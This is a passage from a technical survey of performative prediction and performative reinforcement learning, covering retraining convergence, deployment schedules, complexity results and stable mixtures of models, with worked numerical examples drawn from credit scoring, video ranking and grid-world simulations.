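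Because of the exponent, this guarantee requires very large samples. With ten features and one outcome, m is 11, so halving δ multiplies the required sample by 2,048. The required sample also grows as ε gets smaller, even though a problem with a weak response is nearly an ordinary learning problem. Both effects come from the proof, which requires the sample to resemble the whole distribution in earth mover's distance, and that is more than a learner needs to find a good model.

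Mendler-Dünner and colleagues avoid the exponent by analysing stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model after each example. They replace the requirement on the sample with a limit on the average squared size of the gradient. Only deployed parameters change the data, so their learner must decide when to deploy its updates, a choice that doesn't arise on a fixed distribution.

### Deploy at once or wait?

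Suppose a navigation service forecasts the travel time on one route, and a longer forecast shortens the trip by putting drivers off. The trip takes 30 minutes on a sunny day, rain adds 12 minutes, and each minute of forecast above 30 takes off half a minute. In the rain, a forecast of 42 minutes therefore leads to trips of 36 minutes. If the service retrains fully each time, its rainy-day forecasts are 42, 36, 39, 37.5 and so on, approaching 38, which is correct once drivers have reacted to it.

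With "greedy deploy", the service adjusts its forecast after each trip and publishes it immediately. With "lazy deploy", it keeps the published forecast fixed while it makes many private adjustments, perhaps over many days of different weather, then publishes the result. The number of adjustments before the k-th new deployment grows in proportion to k^α, where the service chooses α.

Both methods converge to the stable model when ε is below γ/β. For greedy deploy, the expected squared distance to the stable model after k updates is at most of order

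1/((γ − εβ)²k).

This is the usual rate for stochastic gradient descent, with the curvature γ replaced by γ − εβ. If εβ/γ is 0.9, the curvature falls to a tenth of γ, and it takes about 100 times as many updates to guarantee the same accuracy as on fixed data.

Lazy deploy approximates full retraining because enough private updates bring the model close to the best fit for the current data. The speed of this fitting doesn't depend on ε. For a given accuracy, lazy deploy needs fewer deployments than greedy deploy but more samples. According to the bounds, reducing the squared distance by a factor of 100 takes about 100 times as many samples and deployments with greedy deploy. With lazy deploy and α = 2, it takes about 10 times as many deployments and about 1,000 times as many samples. As α grows, the sample requirement gets close to that of greedy deploy.

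Reducing the number of deployments matters when each one takes a lot of engineering work or forces people to adapt to a new model. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that a learner who knows the distribution map well enough to simulate it could avoid most deployments by retraining on simulated responses.

In an experiment with synthetic data, the learner estimated the mean of a normal distribution, and the true mean was 10 + εθ when the published estimate was θ. Greedy deploy did better when ε was small, and lazy deploy did better when it was large. But a larger ε also put the starting point farther from the stable estimate. Every run started at 10, while the stable estimate is 10/(1 − ε), which is 12.5 for ε = 0.2 and 100 for ε = 0.9. According to the bounds, the effect of a bad start shrinks much faster under lazy deploy, so some of its advantage at large ε may come from the longer distance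 rather than the stronger response.

### A simulated credit market

Perdomo and colleagues tested the theorem on a semi-synthetic simulation of the bank and its strategic applicants, in which the borrowers' records are real but a formula generates their responses. The records come from a public credit-scoring dataset on the data-science competition site Kaggle and cover 18,357 people, about 45% of whom had defaulted. The bank uses logistic regression to estimate the probability of default from ten features. It penalizes large weights to make the loss strongly convex.

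Applicants respond by changing three of the features, as in the earlier account of strategic classification. In the version used for the paper, each response starts from the applicant's original record. WhyNot, the software package that contains the simulator, also has an option to let changes accumulate. The experiment treats the records as the entire population, so there is no sampling error.

The four values of ε were 0.01, 1, 100 and 1,000. On the original records, β is 4.72 and γ is 0.054, so the threshold γ/β is about 0.011 and only the smallest ε is below it. Retraining converged in a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was too large. The divergence must have occurred at 1,000, because Mendler-Dünner and colleagues later found the stable classifier for ε = 100, about 9,000 times the threshold, by retraining until it converged.

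The theorem's condition was therefore far stricter than necessary for this market. Part of the reason is probably that γ includes only the curvature from the penalty, since a single record adds curvature in just one direction. The loss averaged over thousands of varied borrowers curves more steeply than γ suggests. Gradient descent behaved similarly but took more rounds. It converged for small ε, even though every value tested was above the limit that Perdomo and colleagues had proved for it.

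The value of ε at which retraining fails to settle also depends on the features. In a smaller version with two features, both of which applicants could change, retraining settled close to the optimal classifier at ε = 25 but oscillated at ε = 100. Perdomo and colleagues also tracked the classifier's accuracy before and after each response by the applicants in the full simulation at ε = 80. Accuracy stayed near 70%, so this bank lost little accuracy by using a model that hadn't yet settled.

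Mendler-Dünner and colleagues used the same simulator to compare the two deployment schedules, with the bank seeing one applicant at a time. Greedy deploy was better at ε = 0.001, well inside the range where convergence is guaranteed. At ε = 100, lazy deploy did much better, and it improved further as the bank waited longer between deployments. No theorem covers ε = 100, and they had to choose the step sizes partly by trial and error.

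## What can be guaranteed when the data respond strongly, abruptly or slowly?

The convergence theorem for retraining requires the ratio εβ/γ, written ρ from here on, to be below 1. Above 1, retraining may still converge, as it did in the simulated credit market, but it may also oscillate or diverge. Another method might then find a stable model where retraining fails. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that finding a single stable model is PPAD-complete even when ρ is only slightly above 1, so it is unlikely that any method can do this quickly on every problem.

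### A hard search problem

PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, though finding it may take a very long time. The defining example is a maze of one-way paths, too large to draw, in which each junction has at most one way in and one way out. A path that starts at a junction with a way out but no way in must end somewhere. Following it will reach the end, but the number of steps can grow exponentially with the length of the maze's description. A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to this class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Computing a Nash equilibrium of a general game is one example. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem, and a fast algorithm for one would give fast algorithms for all of them.

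The proof hides another fixed-point problem inside the population's response. Let T be a continuous rule that sends each model in the allowed range to a model in the same range, and suppose that deploying θ produces data at

g(θ) = (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ),

where λ is a small positive number. Under squared loss the best fit to these data is g(θ) itself. A stable model therefore satisfies θ = g(θ), which simplifies to θ = T(θ). Anyone who can find stable models can find fixed points of T, and with a suitable T these give the Nash equilibria of a game.

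When λ is small, g barely moves any model, so ρ is barely above 1. But a model can then look almost stable while far from a fixed point of T, because g moves it only λ times as far as T would. The problem is therefore hard near ρ = 1 only when a precise answer is required. At a tolerance of 0.001, there are hard cases with ρ below 1.07.

The hard cases include squared loss with a linear response, if each parameter has a lower and an upper limit. Without the limits, finding a stable model would only mean solving a system of linear equations, which is easy. The limits require the learner to also work out which parameters sit at a limit, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

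Anagnostides and colleagues also prove a lower bound without assuming that PPAD is hard. It applies to any method that learns about the response only by submitting a model and receiving the best fit to the data that model produces. In the worst case, the number of submissions such a method needs grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

Some problems are still easy. With one parameter and a continuous response, a learner can find a stable model at any ρ by repeatedly halving the search range, because the graph of the response must meet the diagonal, as in the 1954 proofs. Anagnostides and colleagues also give a fast algorithm for approximate stability when ρ is above 1 by a tiny enough amount. For the bank with strategic applicants, the difficulty of finding a stable classifier remains an open question. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that the problem is hard if the bank can also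 set the cost of gaming the classifier, for example through audits, but they suspect that the ordinary version may be easier.

A learner can also bring ρ below 1 by adding the penalty on large parameters described earlier. Anagnostides and colleagues object that a strong penalty may remove the stable models worth finding.

### Retraining towards a signal that the model doesn't control

Hardt describes a kind of response for which the penalty leaves the useful part of the model intact. Suppose a video platform predicts how long visitors will watch each video x, and displays videos with high predictions more prominently. When the platform deploys the predictor f, the average watch time is

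αf*(x) + βf(x).

Here f* is the stable signal, the part of the outcome that no model affects, such as the video's quality. The positive number α is the strength of this signal, and β is now the strength of the model's influence (it has nothing to do with the smoothness constant in ρ). The platform retrains by minimizing

E[(f(x) − y)² + δf(x)²],

where y is the watch time and δ sets the penalty on large predictions.

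The platform can solve this separately for each video. If a video's average watch time is m, the best prediction a minimizes (a − m)² + δa². The slope, 2(a − m) + 2δa, is zero when a = m/(1 + δ). Putting in the formula for m gives

f_{t+1} = (αf* + βf_t)/(1 + δ).

Promotion may also change how often people see each video. This changes each video's weight in the total loss but not the best prediction for it, as long as every video still gets some views and the platform can choose each prediction freely.

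The recursion has a fixed point at αf*/(1 + δ − β), and each round multiplies the distance to it by β/(1 + δ). Retraining therefore converges if |β| < 1 + δ. In an example of how this affects a ranking, video A has a quality of 6 minutes, video B has a quality of 3, and α is 0.1. The platform starts with the ranking reversed, predicting 3 minutes for A and 6 for B.

| Round | β = 0.9, δ = 0 | β = 2, δ = 0 | β = 2, δ = 4 |
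|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A 3, B 6 | A 3, B 6 | A 3, B 6 |
| 1 | A 3.3, B 5.7 | A 6.6, B 12.3 | A 1.32, B 2.46 |
| 2 | A 3.57, B 5.43 | A 13.8, B 24.9 | A 0.648, B 1.044 |
| 4 | A 4.03, B 4.97 | A 57, B 100.5 | A 0.272, B 0.251 |
| 8 | A 4.71, B 4.29 | A 921, B 1,612.5 | A 0.202, B 0.104 |
| Limit | A 6, B 3 | none | A 0.2, B 0.1 |

With β = 0.9, the model's own influence has nine times the weight of quality, but the ranking still becomes correct in the seventh round, because the effect of the starting predictions fades while quality adds the same amount every round. With β = 2 and no penalty, the starting error doubles each round and B stays ahead forever. Adding a penalty of δ = 4 multiplies the error by 0.4 each round instead, and A takes the lead in round 4.

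The penalized model ranks the videos correctly but gets the watch times wrong. When the platform predicts 0.2 and 0.1 minutes, visitors watch for 1 and 0.5 minutes. The size of the predictions depends on δ, which the platform picked for convenience, so only the direction of f* (the proportions between its values) is preserved.

Hardt's alternative to the penalty also keeps only the direction of f*. The platform rescales its predictions to a fixed size before each deployment, so that the starting error can't grow, and each round then turns the predictions further towards f*. This works for any positive β, unless the platform starts at the exact opposite of f*, but it is slower when the influence is strong. With α = 0.1, β = 2 and the stable signal scaled to the same size as the predictions, the tangent of half the angle between the predictions and the signal is guaranteed to halve within about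 15 rounds.

If the formula holds exactly, the platform can recover the missing scale after retraining twice. With δ = 4, the prediction for A falls by 1.68 and then by 0.672. The ratio of these changes, 0.4, equals β/(1 + δ), so β = 2. The platform can then calculate that the stable model for the loss without the penalty is −0.1f*, which predicts −0.6 minutes for A and −0.3 for B. Under the formula, these predictions would match the resulting watch times, but real watch times can't be negative, and the predictions rank the worse video first. A platform that wants the better video on top should keep the penalized model.

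### How much does the linear response matter?

The result depends heavily on β being the same for every video. Hardt also analyses an influence β(x) that varies with x, which gives the fixed point αf*(x)/(1 + δ − β(x)). Suppose promotion barely affects A, with β = 0.5, but strongly affects B, with β = 3.5. With δ = 4, retraining settles at predictions of 0.133 minutes for A and 0.2 for B, so the worse video gets the higher prediction. A much larger δ would restore the right order, because it makes the predictions, and therefore their influence, very small.

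Shrinking the predictions helps only if people respond to their size. Suppose the platform shows the video with the higher prediction first, and first place adds one minute of watch time. Quality still contributes 0.6 minutes for A and 0.3 for B. If B starts in first place, visitors watch it for 1.3 minutes and A for 0.6, so the platform puts B first again after retraining. Neither a penalty nor rescaling changes the order, so retraining never puts A first, even though A is better. Hardt concludes that if clicks depend 90% on the display ranking and 10% on item quality, repeated retraining will eventually settle on quality. That follows when the effect of the ranking is proportional to the predicted score, but it can fail when the effect depends on position.

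Some nonlinear responses do fit the theory. If the outcome is a click or no click, and the log-odds of a click are αf* + βf, retraining with logistic loss follows the same recursion in the log-odds. Hardt extends this to other curves, but the learner then has to know the curve and build it into the loss. The influence can also change over time. As long as its size stays below 1 + δ by a fixed margin, retraining forgets its starting point, though it may never settle, and the platform can no longer read β off two rounds of retraining. (Hardt applies the same recursion to language models that train on their own text.)

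### A cutoff in Wisconsin schools

Abrupt responses arise whenever people act on a prediction only if it crosses a cutoff. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction ran an early warning system that scored the dropout risk of students in grades 6 to 9. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites a study of Wisconsin schools that used the system as evidence that a student's chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff. The department did not tell schools how to act on the scores or systematically record what they did (*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, 2025), so it is hard to know which actions caused the jump.

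If many students have the same features, a tiny change in θ can move all of them across the cutoff, so the distribution map has no finite sensitivity. In a large and varied population, the same change moves only a few students across the cutoff. The map may then be continuous, but ρ can still be far above 1 if many students are close to the cutoff.

### Mixing models instead of choosing one

Farina and Perdomo avoid conditions on the response altogether by letting the learner choose at random among several models. A mixture of models is stable if

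E[DPR(θ, θ)] ≤ E[DPR(θ, φ)] for every model φ, with θ drawn from the mixture.

No single model would have done better on the data that the mixture produced. People respond to whichever model the learner draws from the mixture, so each model has to stay in use long enough for them to respond.

To find such a mixture, the learner needs an algorithm with low regret. Suppose that in each round t it deploys θ_t and receives an example z_t. Its regret after T rounds is

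Regret_T = Σ ℓ(z_t; θ_t) − min_φ Σ ℓ(z_t; φ),

which is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed model on the same examples. (The regret in Jagadeesan and colleagues' bandit algorithm was different, because it compared the learner with the best model on the data that model would itself produce.) A no-regret algorithm makes Regret_T/T shrink to zero for every sequence of examples, even if an opponent chooses each example after seeing the model. Gradient descent with suitably shrinking steps has this property when the loss is convex. So does follow-the-leader, which refits the model to all past examples in every round, when the loss is strongly convex.

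Farina and Perdomo prove that a mixture giving each of the T deployed models probability 1/T is stable to within Regret_T/T on average over the samples.

1. Pick any rival model φ. Its advantage over the mixture is the average over rounds of DPR(θ_t, θ_t) − DPR(θ_t, φ).
2. Because z_t comes from D(θ_t), the difference ℓ(z_t; θ_t) − ℓ(z_t; φ) is an unbiased estimate of the advantage in round t. The errors average to zero, even though each model depends on earlier examples.
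3. The average of these estimated differences is at most Regret_T/T, by the definition of regret.

The proof needs no assumption about how D(θ) depends on θ. A no-regret algorithm's guarantee holds even when an opponent picks the worst possible examples, so it also holds when the examples come from a population that reacts to the model.

In the earlier threshold example, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least ½ and 1 otherwise, so no single model is stable. Mixing forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51 equally produces outcomes of 1 and 0 equally often. Each forecast has a squared loss of 0.2601 on the outcome it produces, while the best fixed forecast, ½, would have a loss of 0.25 on the same data, so the mixture is within 0.0101 of being stable. Mixing forecasts of 0 and 1 equally produces the same data, but each forecast has a loss of 1, so this mixture is 0.75 away from being stable.

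Ordinary retraining alternates between 0 and 1, so mixing its models gives the second, unstable mixture. Follow-the-leader, starting from 0, forecasts 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½ and so on, and the gap of the uniform mixture of its models shrinks towards zero. In this example the mixture is also close to optimal, since ½ has the lowest performative risk.

With one example per deployment, the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T for gradient descent on a convex loss. If the loss is strongly convex, both gradient descent and follow-the-leader achieve a rate of log(T)/T. Unlike the earlier guarantee for retraining on samples, this one doesn't have the dimension of the data in the exponent. However, follow-the-leader trains on the whole history, while the earlier procedure used only data from the latest model.

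The proof, which draws on the theory of no-regret play in games, also works for several learners who influence the same population, such as competing navigation services. Earlier results for this setting required the squares of the learners' ρ values to add up to less than 1, so they did not cover four services with ρ = ½ each.

Mixing doesn't remove the need for a convex loss. Suppose that forecasts range from 0 to 1, the outcome always equals the forecast, and the loss is 1 − (z − θ)², so the learner does better the further its forecast θ is from the outcome z. Every forecast has a loss of 1 on the data it produces. But on the data from any mixture, at least one of the constant forecasts 0 and 1 has an average loss of at most ¾, so every mixture is at least ¼ away from stability. The guarantee doesn't generally cover neural networks, because their losses are usually nonconvex.

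### A stable mixture can still be a bad one

Stable mixtures share the main weakness of stable models, because the definition judges each rival on data that the rival did not influence.

In the earlier example with squared loss and an outcome of 1 + 1.1θ, retraining from 0 diverges. If θ has to stay between −20 and 20, gradient descent from 0 climbs to 20 and stays there. The outcome at 20 is 23, and no allowed forecast is closer to it, so the model is stable. Its performative risk is 9, the highest in the range, while the model at −10 is exactly right and has a risk of 0. Farina and Perdomo present their theorem as an explanation of why common algorithms prevent runaway feedback loops, but in this example the limit on θ is what stops the feedback.

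Perdomo (2025) shows that forecasts can also meet a demanding standard of accuracy, multicalibration, and still be as bad as possible. Multicalibration requires predictions to match average outcomes within every group in a specified collection, at each level of prediction. When the outcomes are binary and the collection of groups is rich enough, a multicalibrated predictor is stable. But for some responses, such a predictor has the highest possible performative risk and explains none of the variation in outcomes.

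A simple response of this kind makes an event certain if the forecast is above ½, impossible if it is below ½, and 50% likely if it is exactly ½. A forecaster who always announces ½ is perfectly calibrated but has a squared loss of ¼, more than any other forecast would have. A forecast of 0 or 1 would also be perfectly calibrated, and its loss would be zero.

Perdomo's paper also gives a method for finding predictions, which the 1954 proofs lacked. The method covers predictions that change outcomes but not features, and it works for abrupt responses because the forecaster can randomize. In the earlier example, the candidate gets 60% of the vote if the published forecast is below 50% and 40% otherwise, so no single forecast comes true. A forecaster who publishes 49.9% half the time and 50.1% the other half is right on average, because the average forecast and the average vote are both 50%,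 but each forecast is still about ten points off.

### Reaching stability with few deployments

A no-regret algorithm may need thousands of deployments. Farina and Perdomo give the example of a social media platform that collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. For a convex loss with d parameters, the algorithm in their *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) finds a mixture within Δ of stability in about d·log(1/Δ) deployments, up to smaller factors.

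The algorithm keeps track of a region of models that might achieve a lower loss than those it deploys. It deploys a model and estimates the slope of the loss on the resulting data. Since the loss is convex, no model on the uphill side can have a lower loss than the deployed model on these data, so the algorithm discards that side. It then deploys a model near the centre of the remaining region and repeats the process.

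A model that outperformed each deployed model on the deployed model's own data would have to lie in the remaining region. Once the region is small enough, no model can outperform them all by more than a small margin. The minimax theorem from game theory then guarantees that some weighting of the deployed models is nearly stable, and the learner can compute the weights without further deployments.

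In the threshold example, this amounts to repeated halving. The first forecast, ½, produces an outcome of 0, so only lower forecasts could do better. The second, ¼, produces 1, so only higher ones could. The next forecasts are ⅜ and 7/16, and the tenth is within a thousandth of ½. An equal mixture of the tenth forecast and ½ has a gap of about 0.0005. The uniform mixture from follow-the-leader needs several thousand deployments to reach a gap that small.

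For tolerances finer than about 1/d, where d is the number of model parameters, no algorithm can use substantially fewer deployments than the new algorithm on every problem. For coarser tolerances, gradient descent may need fewer when d is large, because its guarantee doesn't depend directly on d. The new algorithm is most useful when the model is small and the tolerance is fine.

If ρ is at most 1 and the loss meets the usual conditions, the learner doesn't need to randomize. It can use the single model whose parameters are the weighted average of those in the mixture, which is stable to the same tolerance. The threshold example has no finite ρ, and there the average of 0.49 and 0.51 is ½, which isn't stable.

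### When the response depends on past models

The results so far assume that people respond fully to each new model before the learner collects data. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, drop this assumption. In their framework, the new distribution depends on the previous one as well as on the deployed model:

D_t = Tr(D_{t−1}, θ_t),

where Tr is a fixed transition rule. The state is the current distribution, which carries whatever effects earlier models have left behind. In one version of the rule, a share κ of the population responds to the new model in each round and the rest stays as it was:

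D_t = (1 − κ)D_{t−1} + κD(θ_t).

A slow response can make retraining more stable, because the people who haven't yet responded limit how far the data move each round. Suppose the average outcome is 1 − 1.5θ once everyone has responded to the forecast θ. If everyone responds at once, retraining from 0 gives 1, −0.5, 1.75 and so on, with ever larger swings. If only a fifth of the population responds each round, and the average outcome also starts at 0, retraining gives 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and approaches the stable forecast of 0.4.

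A slow response doesn't make retraining converge when strong feedback pushes the outcome in the same direction as the forecast. With an outcome of 1 + 1.1θ, retraining still diverges, only more slowly. When the feedback is weak enough for retraining to converge, a slow response delays convergence. With an outcome of 1 + 0.5θ, each round halves the distance to the stable forecast if everyone responds at once, but reduces it by only a tenth if a fifth of people respond each round.

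The transition rule can also describe changes in who uses a system. In *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025), the population is a mixture of groups whose shares change according to how accurate the model is on each group. A model with low error in one round may still be a poor choice, because it also determines who the users will be later. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj define the best strategy as indefinitely deploying the single model with the lowest long-term loss. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe this framework as a Markov decision process whose state is the data distribution and whose actions are models. They expect specialized methods to beat general reinforcement learning because, as in the basic setup, one deployment helps evaluate many models.

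Brown, Hod and Kalemaj extend the original convergence results to this setting, with similar conditions on the loss and the response. Farina and Perdomo again place no conditions on the response, so D_t can depend in any way on all the models deployed so far. They call a sequence of models stable if, on average over the rounds, no fixed model would have had a noticeably lower loss on the same data. Any no-regret algorithm produces such a sequence, by the same proof as before.

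The guarantee is weaker than the one for mixtures because it covers only the sequence of models that the learner deployed. A learner that has found a stable mixture can keep drawing models from it if the response has no memory, but if the data also depend on earlier models, deploying the same models in a different order could produce different data. A music service whose recommendations gradually narrow its listeners' tastes could have no regret at any stage, because its models fit the tastes that listeners had at the time and its regret would not include the loss from narrowing those tastes.

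## How does the theory change for a reinforcement learner?

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) extends performative prediction to policies that change their own environment. It replaces the distribution map with an environment map, which assigns to each policy π the rewards r_π and transition probabilities P_π that result from using π. In the earlier credit-limit example, customers who spend more to earn a higher limit may change both the bank's monthly profit at each limit and how often they fall behind on their payments.

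Let V(π, π′) be the value of following π′ in the environment that π produces. It corresponds to the decoupled risk DPR(θ, φ), with reward in place of loss. A policy π is performatively stable if

V(π, π) ≥ V(π, π′) for every policy π′,

and performatively optimal if

V(π, π) ≥ V(π′, π′) for every policy π′.

Retraining now means finding the best policy for the environment that the last policy produced, deploying it, and repeating. Most of the theory concerns stable policies, and aiming for the optimal policy requires different methods and conditions.

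### One state and two actions

Mandal and colleagues use an environment with a single state to show how the two kinds of policy differ. The learner takes action a with probability θ and action b otherwise. Action a gives a reward of ½ − εθ and action b gives a reward of ½ + εθ, where ε is a positive number below ¼. Taking a more often therefore lowers the reward for a and raises the reward for b.

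If θ is above 0, b pays more than a, so the best policy for that environment is to always take b. The only stable policy is therefore θ = 0, which earns ½ per step. The average reward of a policy in its own environment is

θ(½ − εθ) + (1 − θ)(½ + εθ) = ½ + εθ − 2εθ²,

which is highest at θ = ¼, where it equals ½ + ε/8. The optimal policy takes the worse action a quarter of the time because this raises the reward for the better one. A learner that retrains sees only that b pays more, so it stops taking a, and b's extra reward disappears.

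The example also shows a difficulty with retraining. At θ = 0 both actions give a reward of ½, so every policy is equally good in that environment. Retraining could return θ = 0 or θ = 1, and after θ = 1 the learner would have to switch back to b in the next round. Best policies are often tied like this because total reward is linear in how often the learner takes each action. In supervised learning, strong convexity of the loss rules out such ties.

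### Why the supervised proof fails

Mandal and colleagues describe a policy by its occupancy measure so that they can use the convergence argument from supervised learning. For each state s and action a, the occupancy measure gives d(s, a), the expected number of times the learner takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. The policy's value is the sum of d(s, a)·r(s, a) over all states and actions. Dividing d(s, a) by the total for state s gives the probability that the policy takes action a in that state.

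Not every list of numbers is a possible occupancy measure. The visits to each state must equal its starting probability plus γ times the expected arrivals from other states and from itself:

Σ_a d(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a} d(s′, a) P(s | s′, a),

where p₀ is the distribution of starting states and γ is again the discount factor. These equations contain the transition probabilities, so the set of possible occupancy measures changes whenever the policy changes the transitions.

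Consider a customer who starts in good standing and has a 10% chance each month of falling into permanent arrears, whatever limit the bank sets. With γ = 0.9, the discounted number of months in good standing is 1/(1 − 0.9·0.9), or 5.26. If a new policy makes customers less careful and raises the risk to 20%, the number falls to 3.57. No policy can achieve 5.26 in the new environment, so no occupancy measure is possible in both environments.

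The supervised proof could compare the slopes of two expected losses at the same model because any model can be used with any dataset. In reinforcement learning, the best occupancy measure in one environment may be impossible in the other, which leaves no common point at which to compare slopes.

### A penalty on visits and a price for each state

The repair by Mandal and colleagues has two parts. First, they subtract a penalty from the value, so that in each round the learner maximizes

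Σ d(s, a)·r(s, a) − (λ/2)·Σ d(s, a)²

over the occupancy measures that are possible in the current environment. The penalty favours spreading visits over many states and actions, and λ sets its strength. It also removes ties, since the objective now curves downward and has a single highest point.

The second part is to solve the dual problem, which replaces the constraint on each state with a price h(s). The learner may break the constraint for a state but pays in proportion to the violation. For given prices, the best number of visits is

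d(s, a) = [r(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a)·h(s′) − h(s)] / λ.

The correct prices make these visits satisfy the original constraints, and the learner finds them by minimizing a function of h. The environment changes this function but not the set the learner searches, because every list of prices is allowed in every environment. The slopes can therefore again be compared at a common point.

The rest of the proof follows the supervised one.

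1. With A actions, the function of the prices curves upward by at least A(1 − γ)²/λ.
2. A change in the rewards or transitions changes the slopes by a limited amount. The effect of the transitions grows with the size of the prices, but the best prices have a length of at most 3S/(1 − γ)², where S is the number of states, and the argument needs the slopes only there.
3. If the best prices in two environments are close, the formula for d makes the two occupancy measures close as well.

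The formula comes from setting a slope to zero for every state and action, which is correct as long as the rule that visit counts can't be negative doesn't hold any of them at zero.

The theorem also needs a sensitivity condition. When the occupancy measure changes by some distance, the rewards may change by at most ε_r times that distance, and the transition probabilities by at most ε_p times it. Retraining then converges to the stable policy of the penalized problem if

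λ > 12·S^1.5·(2ε_r + 5Sε_p)/(1 − γ)⁴.

As in supervised learning, a strong enough penalty meets the condition for any finite sensitivity.

### What the penalty costs

In an environment with S = 10, γ = 0.9 and ε_r = ε_p = 0.001, the condition requires λ to be above about 197,000. With a penalty this strong, the learner would choose nearly the same policy whatever the rewards were. Completing the square shows that the penalized problem amounts to finding the feasible occupancy measure closest to r/λ. Raising one reward from 0 to 1 therefore moves the solution by at most 1/197,000, while the solution's entries sum to 10.

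The one-state example shows how far the condition can be from what is needed. With the penalty, the best response to a deployed θ is

½ − θ·ε(1 − γ)/λ,

or 0 if this is negative. For ε = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, retraining converges whenever λ is above 0.02. At λ = 0.04, a learner that starts at θ = 0 moves to 0.5, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.3125, and approaches ⅓. At λ = 0.01 it alternates between 0 and 0.5. The theorem's condition for the same example is λ > 4,800, at which point the learner simply takes each action half the time.

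The policy at θ = ⅓ isn't stable under the original rewards. It earns 0.522 per step, while always taking b in the same environment would earn 0.567. Mandal and colleagues prove a general limit on this shortfall, of order

S^1.5·(ε_r + Sε_p)/(1 − γ)⁶.

This bound and a similar one on the shortfall from the optimal policy both go to zero as the response weakens. But for the ten-state environment, the expression is about 350,000 before including an unspecified constant, while total reward can't exceed 10 if each reward is at most 1. So the theorem is more useful as evidence that a penalty can stabilize retraining than as a guide to how large the penalty should be.

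Mandal and colleagues also prove convergence for a learner that takes one gradient step per round. After each step, the learner moves to the nearest occupancy measure that is possible in the new environment. The proof requires ε_p to be below (1 − γ)⁴/(100γ³S), about 0.00000014 in the ten-state example, and raising λ doesn't relax that requirement.

Learning from samples is also harder than in supervised learning, because the learner has no data on what follows an action it never took in a given state. The sample version of the theorem therefore assumes overlap, meaning that the best policy for the current environment visits any state-action pair at most B times as often as the deployed policy does. The number of samples needed grows with B² and with 1/δ⁴, where δ is the allowed distance from the stable occupancy measure, so halving δ multiplies the number by 16.

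### Retraining in a grid world

To see when retraining converges in practice, Mandal and colleagues simulated a grid on which a learner and a group of followers share control of one actor. The learner picks a direction at each step, and the followers can override it. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. Entering a cell subtracts 0.01 for most cells, 0.02 for some, and 0.5 for hazardous ones. The followers lose a further 0.05 when they intervene.

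Each follower plans with a faulty map, on which every ordinary cell has a 30% chance of changing to a random type. The followers may therefore steer the actor away from harmless cells or into hazards. After each new policy, they choose actions with probabilities proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the average value they expect from an action. Their behaviour changes smoothly with the learner's policy when β is small, but at large β they almost always choose the action with the highest Q, so a small change in the policy can change which action they choose.

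With λ = 1, retraining converged when the followers responded smoothly, but not at β = 200. With β fixed at 10, it converged only when λ was large enough, and it converged faster as λ increased. Gradient steps converged when the step size was at most about 1/λ and diverged when it was much larger. When the learner used sampled trajectories, more trajectories brought it closer to the stable policy.

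These results match the theorem in the direction of each effect but not in the size of the penalty. In an environment with only ten states and the same discount factor, λ = 1 would satisfy the theorem's condition only if both sensitivities were below about five billionths. The convergence plots show how much the occupancy measure changes from round to round, but not how much reward the learner gives up for a larger λ.

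### Environments that change gradually

The followers in that simulation adjust fully before the learner retrains. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) lets each new environment depend on the previous one as well as on the deployed policy, as Brown, Hod and Kalemaj had done for supervised learning. The parameter ι limits how strongly the environment responds to the policy, and ε limits how strongly it depends on its previous form. Both are below 1, so the environment settles if the learner keeps deploying the same policy. A policy is stable if it is the best one for the environment it eventually produces.

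Rank and colleagues compare three schedules:

- **Repeated retraining** updates the policy after every round.
- **Delayed retraining** keeps each policy in place for k rounds and then trains on data from the last of them.
- **Mixed delayed retraining** also waits k rounds but trains on data from all of them, with more from the later rounds. If each round supplies v times as many samples as the one before, then k = 3 and v = 2 give shares of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7.

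Delayed retraining runs each policy for k rounds before updating it. This gives the environment time to settle, so the learner trains on an environment closer to the one the policy eventually produces. When the learner knows the environment exactly, the guarantees require a penalty smaller by a factor of ι, ignoring constants. If the environment responds weakly to the policy but changes slowly, the learner can therefore use a weaker penalty and stay closer to the original rewards. Delayed retraining also needs fewer updates, though it may take more rounds in total.

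Delayed retraining discards the data from the first k − 1 rounds. Mixed retraining also uses data from those rounds, so its sample is larger but partly outdated. It works best when the environment changes slowly, because older samples are then still nearly correct.

Rank and colleagues tested the schedules on a similar grid with one follower, whose new policy was a weighted average of its previous policy and its full response to the learner. They ran 20 trials with k = 3, v = 1.1 and 1,000 trajectories per round. Mixed retraining converged fastest when the full response had a weight of 0.15 or 0.5, and even at 0.85 and 0.95, where the environment has almost no memory and there is little reason to wait.

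Rank and colleagues attribute the result at high weights to sample size. With these settings, the mixed schedule can train on about 2,700 trajectories per update, compared with 1,000 for each of the others, so its updates are less noisy. The experiment therefore supports reusing old data more clearly than it supports waiting. The theorem for mixed retraining doesn't cover these settings, because it requires v above 1/ε. If the environment keeps half of its previous form each round, ε is about ½, so v would have to be above 2.

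### Corrupted records

Retraining can also go wrong when some records are false, as might happen if someone creates fake accounts to influence a recommender system. Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic (2025), in *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, assume that an adversary can replace a fraction ε of the records, choosing any reward and any next state. A few false rewards can greatly distort an ordinary average. If 990 records show a reward of 1 and ten false ones show 1,000, the average is 10.99.

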